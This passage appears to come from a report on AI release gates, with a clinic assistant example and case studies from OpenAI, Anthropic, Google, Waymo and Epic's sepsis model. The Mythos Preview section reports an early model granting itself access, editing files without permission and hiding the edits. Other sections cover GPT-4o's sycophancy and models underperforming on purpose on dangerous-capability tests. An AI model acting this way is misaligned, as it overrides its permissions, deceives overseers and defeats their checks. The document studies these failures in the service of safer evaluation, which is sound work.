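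OpenAI's separation of decisive from informational tests addresses part of this mid-2025 critique. The Gemini 3.5 Flash card, published almost a year after the critique, does not address it, because it reports that extra testing found the model below Google's critical level for hacking without giving the score or the level.

Brookings published *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) in September 2026, after leading AI companies had called for outside evaluators to work inside them. As the title suggests, an evaluator could spend months inside a company and still publish nothing that lets a reader check its claims. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, therefore asks these evaluators to disclose their methods, their findings and the terms of their access. It also asks companies to let evaluators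 report where they disagree with one another or with company staff. Readers need the same information from a company's own report.

### Why developers withhold scenarios

Developers have good reasons not to publish every scenario. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the organisation reports top scores only on tasks it keeps at least partly private, to reduce overfitting and contamination. Some scenarios are also dangerous to publish, such as detailed questions about making a pathogen, and replayed conversations may contain private information about users.

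None of these reasons justifies withholding the number of scenarios, the failure counts, the scoring rules or the settings. The clinic can publish the whole table entry about cancellations without revealing any test messages. Developers can also release retired scenarios, or a sample written like the hidden ones, so that outsiders can look for faulty questions and unfair scoring. The sample should be drawn at random, because a public set can be easier than the hidden one. With the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on ARC-AGI-3's public games, while its main reported score was 7.8%.

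## Turning results into a release decision

Version 2.5 of the clinic's appointment assistant now goes through the full release suite, and someone has to decide whether the results are good enough. The clinic should have set the rule for that decision before running the suite.

### Four kinds of gate

A *minimum score* is the simplest gate. The clinic might require the assistant to pass 95% of routine scenarios in each language. Anyone can check the result, but every failure counts the same, so it suits failures that are inconvenient but not dangerous.

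A gate can instead require a new version to be no worse than the last one. This works well for frequent updates if the clinic defines "no worse" carefully. Suppose a new version is truly 3 points worse, and the two versions get different results on 10% of 200 matched scenarios. A rule that blocks only statistically significant losses would miss this loss about three times in four, and more often with a smaller suite. A better approach is to set the largest acceptable loss and require the developer to rule out anything bigger. Ruling out a 3-point loss takes about 700 matched scenarios if the versions are equally good. The gate also needs a fixed minimum score, because ten releases that each lose one point would lose ten points in total.

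A *no critical failure* gate blocks a release after a single failure of a named kind, such as leaving a patient with chest pain without a nurse. A clean result over 600 runs is good evidence of a failure rate below 0.5%, but an assistant that fails 0.1% of the time still has a 45% chance of failing this gate. Developers have to aim far below the 0.5% limit, because an assistant would need a failure rate of 0.01% to pass 94% of the time.

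The remaining kind is a *reasoned case judged by people*, which engineers call a safety case. The developer writes an argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use, and people who didn't write it decide whether it holds. A safety case can include things that no score captures, such as whether the developers understand why an earlier failure happened. But nobody can calculate how often the judges will be wrong, and a judge who wants to meet a launch date can usually find an argument for release.

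These gates combine well if people are free to block a model that passed the numerical gates but need a formal waiver to release one that failed them.

### What a pass mark lets through

Suppose the clinic wants an assistant that handles at least 95% of routine messages correctly, and asks for 190 passes in 200 scenarios. If the true success rate is p and the scenarios are independent, the chance of passing the gate is the sum

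Σ C(200, k) (1 − p)ᵏ p²⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, for k = 0 to 10,

where k is the number of failures and C(200, k) is the number of ways to choose which k scenarios fail. An assistant that truly succeeds 93% of the time gets through with probability 16.6%, or about one time in six. One that truly succeeds 96% of the time is blocked 18% of the time.

The clinic can run more scenarios or ask for stronger proof. Under a *confidence-bound rule*, it releases the assistant only if the test shows, with 95% confidence, that the assistant's true success rate is above 95%. This requires at least 196 passes in 200 scenarios, or 771 in 800.

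| Rule | True rate 93% | True rate 95% | True rate 96% | True rate 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 190 of 200 | 17% | 58% | 82% | over 99% |
| 760 of 800 | 1% | 54% | 93% | over 99% |
| 196 of 200 (confidence bound) | 0.1% | 3% | 10% | 63% |
| 771 of 800 (confidence bound) | under 0.1% | 4% | 33% | over 99% |

*Chance that the assistant is released.*

Running 800 scenarios instead of 200 with the same 95% pass mark nearly eliminates the bad releases and cuts the wrongful blocks from 18% to 7%. However, an assistant whose true success rate is exactly 95% still passes about half the time. The confidence-bound rule fixes this by requiring the developer to show that the assistant meets the standard, but with only 200 scenarios it blocks more than a third of assistants that succeed 98% of the time. Choosing a rule is much easier for a team that can run 800 scenarios.

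The choice of rule depends on which mistake does more harm. The plain pass mark is fine if a failure means that a patient has to answer a needless question, but if it means a missed emergency, the clinic should accept wrongly blocking some releases.

All these figures are for one attempt. With three attempts, each on fresh scenarios, the 93% assistant has a 42% chance of getting through.

### Outcomes, thresholds and waivers

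If the assistant fails a gate, the clinic could still release it without delay for narrower use, for example to answer only English messages while receptionists answer those in Spanish. The software has to be able to enforce this limit, because patients won't read the operating range before they write.

The clinic could also release the model with *added safeguards*, such as the separate symptom check in version 2.5. The tested system must then include the safeguard, and the safeguard must run wherever the model does. Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report that one of its safeguards had not run everywhere its models did. The company uses classifiers, small programs that block help with biological weapons, and first released models with them in May 2025. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers were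 missing from contractors' conversations until April 2026. A test of the public product during those eleven months would have missed the gap, because the classifiers were running there.

The person accountable for any harm should set the threshold. At the clinic, that is the medical director, not the software company. A sensible starting point is how well people do the job now. If receptionists miss 1% of urgent messages, a limit of 0.5% would be an improvement, but no test can show that the model meets a limit of zero.

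Some gates will turn out to be wrong, for example because a scenario has a faulty answer key. The clinic can correct the key and recalculate the score without a waiver, which is needed only to release a model that failed a sound test. One named person should sign each waiver, preferably someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the launch, and it should state the reason, an expiry date and how users will be protected in the meantime. The clinic should also count its waivers, because a gate that managers waive at every other release no longer controls what gets released.

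Organisations can waive rules without calling it a waiver. In a 2024 review of its safety policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) listed four ways it had not followed the policy exactly. It had finished one round of tests three days late, replaced some specified tasks, left out standard techniques for getting a model's best performance, and not designed the tests in one field to show the required safety margin. The company judged that none of this had mattered much. It then rewrote the policy with a longer interval between tests and without the fixed margin. Both changes may have been right, and the company deserves credit for publishing the list, but the changes brought the policy closer to what the company had already done.

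### Staged rollout and rollback

Even a good gate lets some bad versions through, so a release should start small. The clinic could first run the assistant in *shadow mode*, where it drafts replies that only receptionists see. The clinic could then let it answer 10% of patients directly, and later all of them. Each stage needs its own gate, with a numeric threshold for returning to the previous version.

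How much a stage reveals depends on traffic. Suppose the assistant has a fault that appears once in 2,000 messages. The clinic receives 10,000 messages a month, so a month-long stage at 10% of traffic has only a 39% chance of including at least one case. For a service with 100 million conversations a day, a single day at 0.1% would include about 50. A small organisation therefore learns less from a staged rollout than a large one does, but the rollout still protects its patients, who encounter about a tenth as many failures during the 10% stage as they would under a full release.

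The staff should practise the rollback before they need it, and they have to know what it won't undo. Going back to version 2.4 would not restore the appointments that version 2.5 had cancelled, and a company that has published a model's weights can't recall them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had most of these tools when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. On 2 May 2025, it published an unusually frank account of what went wrong.

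The update combined several changes that had each looked useful alone, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. Before launch, OpenAI ran its standard tests of ability and behaviour, safety tests, and a trial in which a small share of users got the new version. The test scores were generally good, and the users in the trial seemed to like it. But some expert testers, who talk to each new model at length, reported that its behaviour felt slightly off.

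OpenAI gave the quantitative results more weight than the concerns and released the new version. The rollout began on 24 April and reached everyone the next day. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning that it tended to please users at the expense of honesty. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April, the company had changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

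No test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI's researchers were already studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but the release process didn't yet include that work. A high average over the existing tests therefore couldn't show whether the model was sycophantic. The user trial was also weaker evidence than it looked. The update had partly trained the model to earn users' approval, and the trial measured that same approval, so its results would look good even if the model was getting worse.

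A week's delay to find out what felt off to the testers would have been a very small setback compared with withdrawing the model in public, although their doubts were vague and unquantified, and a company that stopped for every such doubt would release very little. OpenAI concluded that it had made the wrong call. It promised to treat problems of honesty, reliability and personality as grounds for blocking a launch even where the evidence is qualitative, and to add tests for sycophancy. The rollback worked, but the rollout gave OpenAI almost no protection because it had reached everyone within two days.

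### Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview was a different sort of failure, since Anthropic was worried about the model from the start. According to its system card, early signs of strong abilities led Anthropic to hold a 24-hour alignment review before employees could use an early version widely. It was the first time the company had required such a review before internal use, and the version passed.

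The most concerning behaviour appeared afterwards, when employees gave the model real work. It gave itself extra access and made destructive changes, as described in the section on keeping suites separate. In one case in the system card, an early version found a way to edit files it had no permission to edit, then kept the edits out of the project's change history. Anthropic estimated that early versions took a forbidden action and tried to hide it in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions. At that rate, a suite of 10,000 realistic scenarios would have at most about a 10% chance of including one case.

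Rarity is only part of the explanation. Inside Anthropic, the model had tools, permissions and long tasks that the suite didn't reproduce, so some of the failures could not occur in testing. Anthropic had also checked its training tasks earlier for ones that might reward bad behaviour and fixed many of them, but it had not measured how well this check worked, and it trained on some faulty tasks before it caught them. Monitoring during training also showed the model trying to widen its access when something blocked it.

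Anthropic retrained the model and then released it only to a small group of customers. In its April 2026 risk assessment, it called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far and the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". Both can be true, because a more capable model with more freedom can do more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaves. The assessment also contains a good reason to distrust the "no worse than the last one" gate. Anthropic had relied partly on earlier models' acceptable behaviour in use, but it gave that argument less weight here because the jump in ability was larger than between earlier releases.

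An agent with access to valuable systems is already released on its first day of internal use. In this case, staged rollout worked as intended because employees encountered the problem before customers did, but the agent was tested on the company's own infrastructure.

### How the largest developers decide

The leading developers' written policies mostly concern catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or AI that takes over AI research. A high score on a test for a dangerous ability is a warning sign, whereas a robustness suite like the clinic's blocks a model that scores too low. A release therefore looks safer if the model deliberately underperforms on the dangerous-ability test or if the test setup is weak.

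Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) is closest to the reasoned case. Staff experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the report is adequate and what to do about training and release. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board, normally learn of the decision afterwards. Their approval is required only if the company's argument relies heavily on the claim that its models add little to the risk other companies' models already create.

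The policy binds Anthropic mainly to procedures, such as publishing the reports, disclosing when it has redacted something, and showing the full text to at least 200 employees. Its plans for better safeguards are public goals, not commitments. Anthropic promises to delay a model if it has a clear lead with a "highly capable" model and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises a delay if all its competitors with such models can make that argument and its own protections are weaker. "Highly capable" means, roughly, that models could replace the company's entire research staff at no more than five times the cost, or that AI has probably doubled the pace of AI progress. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls this a very high bar. Anthropic may still choose to pause in other cases.

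Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy were stricter as written. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that the February 2026 rewrite broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions. A leader of the rewrite replies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the old text made it easy to believe the company would pause on its own, and accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

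Anthropic's conditions for release don't include a test score. In 2024 it explained that tests fixed in advance may miss new risks or be too cautious, and that the best tests change too often for a board to approve each one. These are real problems, and the first is what happened with GPT-4o. But without a fixed result, outsiders can't tell what would have stopped a release. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research on 8 July 2026, a week before the date covered by its August Risk Report. It said the change brought the wording closer to what it had always meant. That may well be true, but the main purpose of fixing a release criterion early is to prevent doubts about changes like this one.

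The tests are also becoming less informative. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that ruling out its research threshold for Claude Opus 4.6 had required more subjective judgement than it would like. By August its best task-based tests of this ability had saturated, as a security commentator notes in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), so further improvement would no longer show in the scores. The same report raised its rating of the risk of misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", but the policy does not require that change to block a release.

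Some of Google's release gates are firmer. Its model cards state that models met required "launch thresholds" for child safety, which expert teams set, though the cards don't give the thresholds. For severe risks, Google defines *critical capability levels*, at which a model could cause serious harm without extra protection. If a model reaches one, a governance body must accept a safety case before general release. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses that model against such levels for weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It also covers outside testing and, for weapons, whether the model recognised tests or underperformed on purpose. On automated research, Google found no significant speed-up of the whole process, although AI now does some parts of the work.

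The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts abilities in biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement into levels. A model at the "High" level needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a model at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, but the company's leadership decides. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

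At all three companies, a binding result is usually a judgement, informed by individual scores, that a model has crossed a capability level. Ordinary robustness results, such as how often a model invents tool results in unfamiliar conditions, also mostly inform decisions without binding them, as do forecasts from Deployment Simulation. Anthropic writes that safety evaluations help it decide whether a model is ready, which safeguards to ship with it, and what to work on next. A hospital or bank that buys one of these models needs its own release gate, because it can't assume that the developer's gate covered the failures it cares about.

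### Evaluators inside the company

If the release decision rests on judgement, outsiders need a way to check it. Until 2026 they mostly tested finished models or read reports. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive promised on 12 September 2026 to let evaluators work inside the company. Six days later the company named the consulting firm Accenture as one of them. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, followed in October.

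Six METR staff now have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. METR publishes its own assessments, which Anthropic can't veto. Anthropic can require redactions in set categories, such as customer data and details of a model's design, but METR may state publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) reported that OpenAI had not announced a comparable plan as of 19 October.

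The early results are useful. METR had already found that the automated research section of Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Reviewers who had seen private evidence thus disagreed publicly and substantively with Anthropic about a gate, though almost four months after 15 July.

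METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for its main conclusions. The redactions, which Anthropic said were meant to avoid helping other AI developers, limit how much of the reasoning readers can check.

Funding is the more familiar threat to an evaluator's independence, but an evaluator that refuses payment still needs companies to grant it access again. Anthropic pays Accenture, though Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that the company thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic does not pay METR, which also refuses donations from AI companies and their staff. Yet METR admits in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with several companies, that its need for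 good relations affected the design. It let companies leave the pilot quietly, seldom fought redactions, and sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that was neither well supported nor central.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside large banks. The comparison leaves out that bank examiners work for an agency with legal powers. METR can tell the public that a release was a mistake, but it can't stop a release. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report.

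### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring the kind of testing described so far. Article 15 requires *high-risk* systems, such as those that screen job applicants or prioritize emergency patients, to have appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to keep them consistent throughout their lifetime. The systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise in their surroundings, and their instructions must state their accuracy and how the provider measured it. Article 9 adds that providers must test before release against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance, which amounts to a release gate. The Act doesn't set the thresholds, so a provider could meet its wording with 190 passes in 200 or with 771 in 800, and much depends on technical standards.

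In 2026, lawmakers postponed the start of these duties from 2 August that year to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. The duties probably wouldn't cover an assistant that only books appointments, but they might cover one that decides which patients need urgent care, so the clinic should get legal advice before it expands the assistant's job.

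Separate rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. Developers of the most powerful models must evaluate them and reduce any "systemic" risks. They can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed and Meta has declined to sign. Signatories must set their own criteria for acceptable risk before they see the results, leave a safety margin, and go ahead only if the model meets those criteria. Otherwise they must add safeguards, restrict the model, or hold it back. They must also send the Commission a report on the model and, with some exceptions, bring in independent evaluators.

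In the United States, the national framework is voluntary. President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed an accord at the White House on 29 September 2026. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to work with independent auditors, who would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, and to try to keep their tools from breaking into other systems. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says the accord also covers internal controls and board oversight. The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), and the published accounts mention no test that a model must pass before release.

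California goes further with SB 53, a law in effect since January 2026 that requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. A developer can change its framework but must publish the new version and explain the change.

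## Release decisions for driverless cars and medical software

Carmakers and medical device makers worked under safety rules long before anyone released a language model. Their experience shows that held-out scenarios can help with release decisions, but that a company can run thousands of them and still miss problems.

### Waymo's scenarios and its reference driver

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, can't drive the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation before every software update, so it relies partly on scenario tests. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes Waymo's suite for situations in which another road user does something surprising and the car must brake or swerve.

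The scenarios come from three sources. Experts combine types of road user, movement and road feature, and drop combinations that lie outside the operating range or can't lead to a conflict. They compare the list with police crash records and with video from ordinary drivers' cars, which also supply realistic speeds. Waymo's own road tests add cases that the list missed. The scored tests all run in simulation. Their sensor data usually comes from staged recordings on a closed track, but some scenarios use recordings from public roads and others are fully synthetic.

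When Waymo prepared to launch in San Francisco and central Phoenix, it started with scenarios from the suburbs of Phoenix. In San Francisco, its cars were 50 times as likely to meet crowds of more than 20 pedestrians, so the team added scenarios in which someone suddenly leaves a crowd. In another new scenario, a pedestrian jumps from the back of a double-parked truck.

The benchmark is a simulated driver called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". It is never drunk or distracted, and its reaction times come from data on attentive human drivers. In reconstructions of real fatal crashes, it reduced the risk of serious injury by 84% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. The simulation gives NIEON an advantage over any human driver by trying braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, then keeping the best result.

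Waymo runs the car's software and the reference driver through the same scenarios and counts collisions and likely serious injuries. The software must do at least as well as the reference driver on both measures in each of 35 groups of scenarios, so good results with trucks can't make up for poor ones with cyclists. The reference driver reacts faster in scenarios with pedestrians and cyclists, so the standard is stricter there.

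Testers learn little from such a comparison if collisions are either easy or impossible to avoid in every scenario. Kusano and colleagues therefore change the reference driver's reaction time in fixed steps and check whether its collision rate changes significantly in each group of scenarios. If it doesn't, they add scenarios to that group. The check doesn't involve the car's own software, so testers can do it before they see the car's results.

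The suite for San Francisco and central Phoenix had more than 13,000 scenarios, and the car met the criteria. The paper doesn't give collision totals for the car and the reference, so a reader can't tell by how much it passed.

Waymo also checked the suite's coverage against 419 simulated collisions from road tests, each showing what might have happened if the test driver had not taken over. The suite did not cover 106 of them (25%), including 46 that involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in novel ways. Waymo added scenarios for the missing cases. Repeating the check on the next batch of road tests would show whether the additions had worked.

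Engineers can also use the suite to test individual software changes, so it is not held out from development. Waymo looks for unknown failures in other ways, such as running new software on recordings of past drives.

### Twelve criteria and a board

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) proposes twelve criteria for approving a release, based on Waymo's practice. One is collision avoidance. The others include predicted crash rates compared with human drivers, compliance with road rules, cybersecurity, and "impeded progress", which covers cars that stop, slow down or get stranded where they shouldn't.

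The company sets its targets before each evaluation. An expert responsible for each method reports on the results, a committee of senior leaders recommends a decision, and a Safety Board decides. This process follows the approach described in the previous section, in which people judge a reasoned case. No criterion automatically outranks the others, although single events have led to blocked releases or restrictions on cars already in service.

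The board also decides how to release the software. It can bar driving in dense fog, update a few cars first, or cap the fleet's mileage in each city. Suppose a hidden fault would injure one person per million miles. A cap of 200,000 miles a week would limit expected injuries to one every five weeks while staff look for signs of the fault.

Favarò and colleagues don't publish the targets, because they think industry and regulators should first agree on what to measure. Outsiders therefore know what Waymo tests but not the pass marks. Waymo (2025) acknowledges that companies have no consensus on how to show that a car is ready. California does require outside approval of the operating range, and a Waymo filing shows that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles approved Waymo's on 21 November 2025.

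### The school buses in Austin

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals. Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to do so in Austin. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can order recalls, opened an investigation on 17 October 2025. By 17 November, Waymo had updated the software in all the affected vehicles, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Waymo filed a formal recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December.

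Waymo's cars continued to pass school buses illegally after the update. CBT News reported 19 cases by early December, including one on 1 December, two weeks after the whole fleet had the new software. Waymo then ran tests with the school district's buses. The count had reached 24 by 20 January 2026, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026). Good Morning America reported in December that nobody had been hurt.

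A better bus detector might not have been enough to prevent one of the January cases. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. The car queried a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

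A test of the software alone could have ended when the car stopped and counted the stop as a success. But the system that failed included a human assistant, so a release suite should include the assistant's answers, including wrong ones. For example, testers could check whether the car stays stopped when the assistant's answer contradicts flashing lights visible to the car's cameras.

The 13,000 collision avoidance scenarios could not have settled the matter either, because they cover surprising moves by others, and a stationary bus makes none. School buses belong under compliance with road rules. Waymo had published that criterion months before the investigation, so the gap must have been in its scenarios, its targets or its fixes. (Five human drivers also passed the bus on 12 January, which is a good argument for comparing cars with an attentive driver and not with whoever happens to be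 on the road.)

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. More than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, and people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's account of a city hearing on the event in March 2026. The mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

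Waymo's cars treat a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). Waymo said the cars handled 7,000 dark signals on the day of the power failure. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that mobile networks also failed, which made it harder for cars to reach the assistants.

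Testing one car at a time would not reveal this kind of failure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that assistants can answer 100 requests a minute, and each of 1,000 cars drives for five minutes between requests. The assistants can serve each car only once every ten minutes, so each car drives for five minutes and waits for five. Half the fleet is stopped at any moment, although a lone car would get its answer in seconds.

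The 7,000 handled signals are also weaker evidence than they appear, because they all came from one power cut and so count as a single family of related cases when estimating how the fleet copes with power cuts. Waymo's criterion for impeded progress accounts for fleet size, but the scenario still has to include the whole fleet, the assistants and the phone network. Waymo promised a software update, and Republic World's *California Examines Incidents of Stalled Waymo Robotaxis After San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that a state regulator was looking into the incidents.

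### The UN regulation

The United Nations body for vehicle rules adopted its first global regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It passed the same requirements under two treaties because not all countries belong to the same one. CTV News reports that a UN official told AFP he expected the rules to take effect in January 2027. Countries can object or opt out before then, according to a legal notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026).

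The *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026) requires manufacturers to test in simulation, on a track and on real roads, run a safety management system, write a safety case and monitor vehicles after release. A leader of the drafting group told a UN session in March that the rules rely more on the management system, safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to a report on GlobalAutoRegs.

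Two manufacturers could therefore meet the regulation with quite different suites. That flexibility is sensible, because manufacturers would soon train for a fixed public list of scenarios. But it also requires the approving authority to have staff who can spot a missing scenario. Draft guidance on what evidence manufacturers should supply was due at a UN meeting in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

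### The Epic sepsis model

In medicine, the nearest equivalent of a held-out suite is *external validation*, which tests a finished model on patients from a hospital that supplied none of its training data. The best-known case concerns sepsis, in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its organs. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often can't tell at first who has sepsis.

Epic Systems, whose patient record software runs in more than half of US hospitals, built a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Epic developed it using more than 400,000 patient records from three health systems, Healthcare Innovation reports. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model before researchers at the University of Michigan published an independent test in 2021. They examined 38,455 stays at their own hospital between December 2018 and October 2019, during which the model calculated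 a score every 15 minutes.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Model raised an alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

Epic's sepsis prediction model missed 67% of sepsis cases. It also raised an alert in 17% of stays without sepsis, and only about one alert in eight was right. Its AUROC was 0.63, where guessing scores 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

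Some of that difference comes from how the two evaluations defined sepsis and which scores they counted, rather than from the change of hospital. Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes and dated its start from the moment a doctor intervened. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores recorded after a doctor had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but answered a different question. Evaluating the model on the same Michigan patients under both definitions would separate the effect of the definition from that of the new hospital.

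The definition matters because the model used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection, so a model can score well by detecting the doctor's suspicion. In a later study of 77,000 patients, the University of Michigan (2024) found that the model appeared accurate on predictions made after patients had received tests or treatment for sepsis, when a warning is of little use.

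TechTarget reported Epic's reply that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed. These were the flagged patients who had not received timely antibiotics, and finding them earlier could be valuable. But staff would have had to respond to alerts in about 38 hospital stays to find each one.

### What happened to the model

Other hospitals got very different results from the same software. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external AUROCs ranging from 0.47 (slightly worse than guessing) to 0.83. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

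Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. To compare the health systems, the team set the alert threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases it could score.

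| Health system | AUROC | Alert threshold | Flagged patients with sepsis | Sepsis cases left out | Share of all cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% | 42% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% | 51% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% | 54% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% | 48% |

The new version beat the old one everywhere. However, the study left out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet, because Epic advises against using scores for them. The last column counts these patients as missed, which lowers Michigan's 60% to 42%. The thresholds also don't transfer between hospitals. A hospital like Michigan would catch far fewer cases if it copied Emory's threshold of 37.

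This study tests the model on later patients at the same hospitals, after all four health systems had tuned it on their own records, so it is not strictly external validation. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say how the model would perform without tuning. As of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, and more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

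Models don't always fail when used at a new site. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) found that Duke University's sepsis model had AUROCs of 0.906 to 0.960 in the emergency departments of another health system.

### Silent trials and drift

Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, tested the second version before deciding whether to use it. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) trained it on local records and used it to score every adult patient for almost six months without showing anyone the results (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*). This is the shadow mode recommended earlier for the clinic's appointment assistant. It is especially useful in medicine, because an alert that staff can see may change the treatment and so change the outcome it was meant to predict.

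The AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis the team used. It also depended on the mix of patients. Under the definition that gave 0.89 overall, the AUROC was only 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department. The overall task was easier because two-thirds of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, few of whom had sepsis.

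Dutta and colleagues also calculated the AUROC for each week to look for *drift*, a decline in performance as patients or hospital practices change, and found none. The group had about 240 sepsis cases a week. A hospital with five a week would need almost a year to see as many, and by then a faulty model could have done a lot of harm. Small hospitals should therefore also watch for changes they can see at once, such as a new laboratory test or a jump in the share of patients who trigger an alert.

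### What the US regulator requires

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including some software. Its 2022 guidance classified sepsis-alarm software as a device, but hospitals had already adopted Epic's first sepsis model without an FDA review. Most devices reach the market after their makers show that they are "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, a test similar to the "no worse than the last one" gate.

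For AI medical devices, draft guidance from January 2025 recommends test data that is independent of the training data and represents the patients the device is meant for. It also recommends reporting results by sex, age, race and other relevant groups. It doesn't set a single pass mark, which would make little sense for products as different as a sepsis alarm and a skin cancer detector.

A *predetermined change control plan* lets a developer get approval for future updates in advance. Congress authorised these plans in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on their use for AI devices in December 2024. The developer describes the planned changes, explains how it will retrain and test the model, sets the results the model must achieve, and assesses the risks. It can then release an update without a new application if the update stays within the plan and passes the tests, but it must hold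 back any update that fails.

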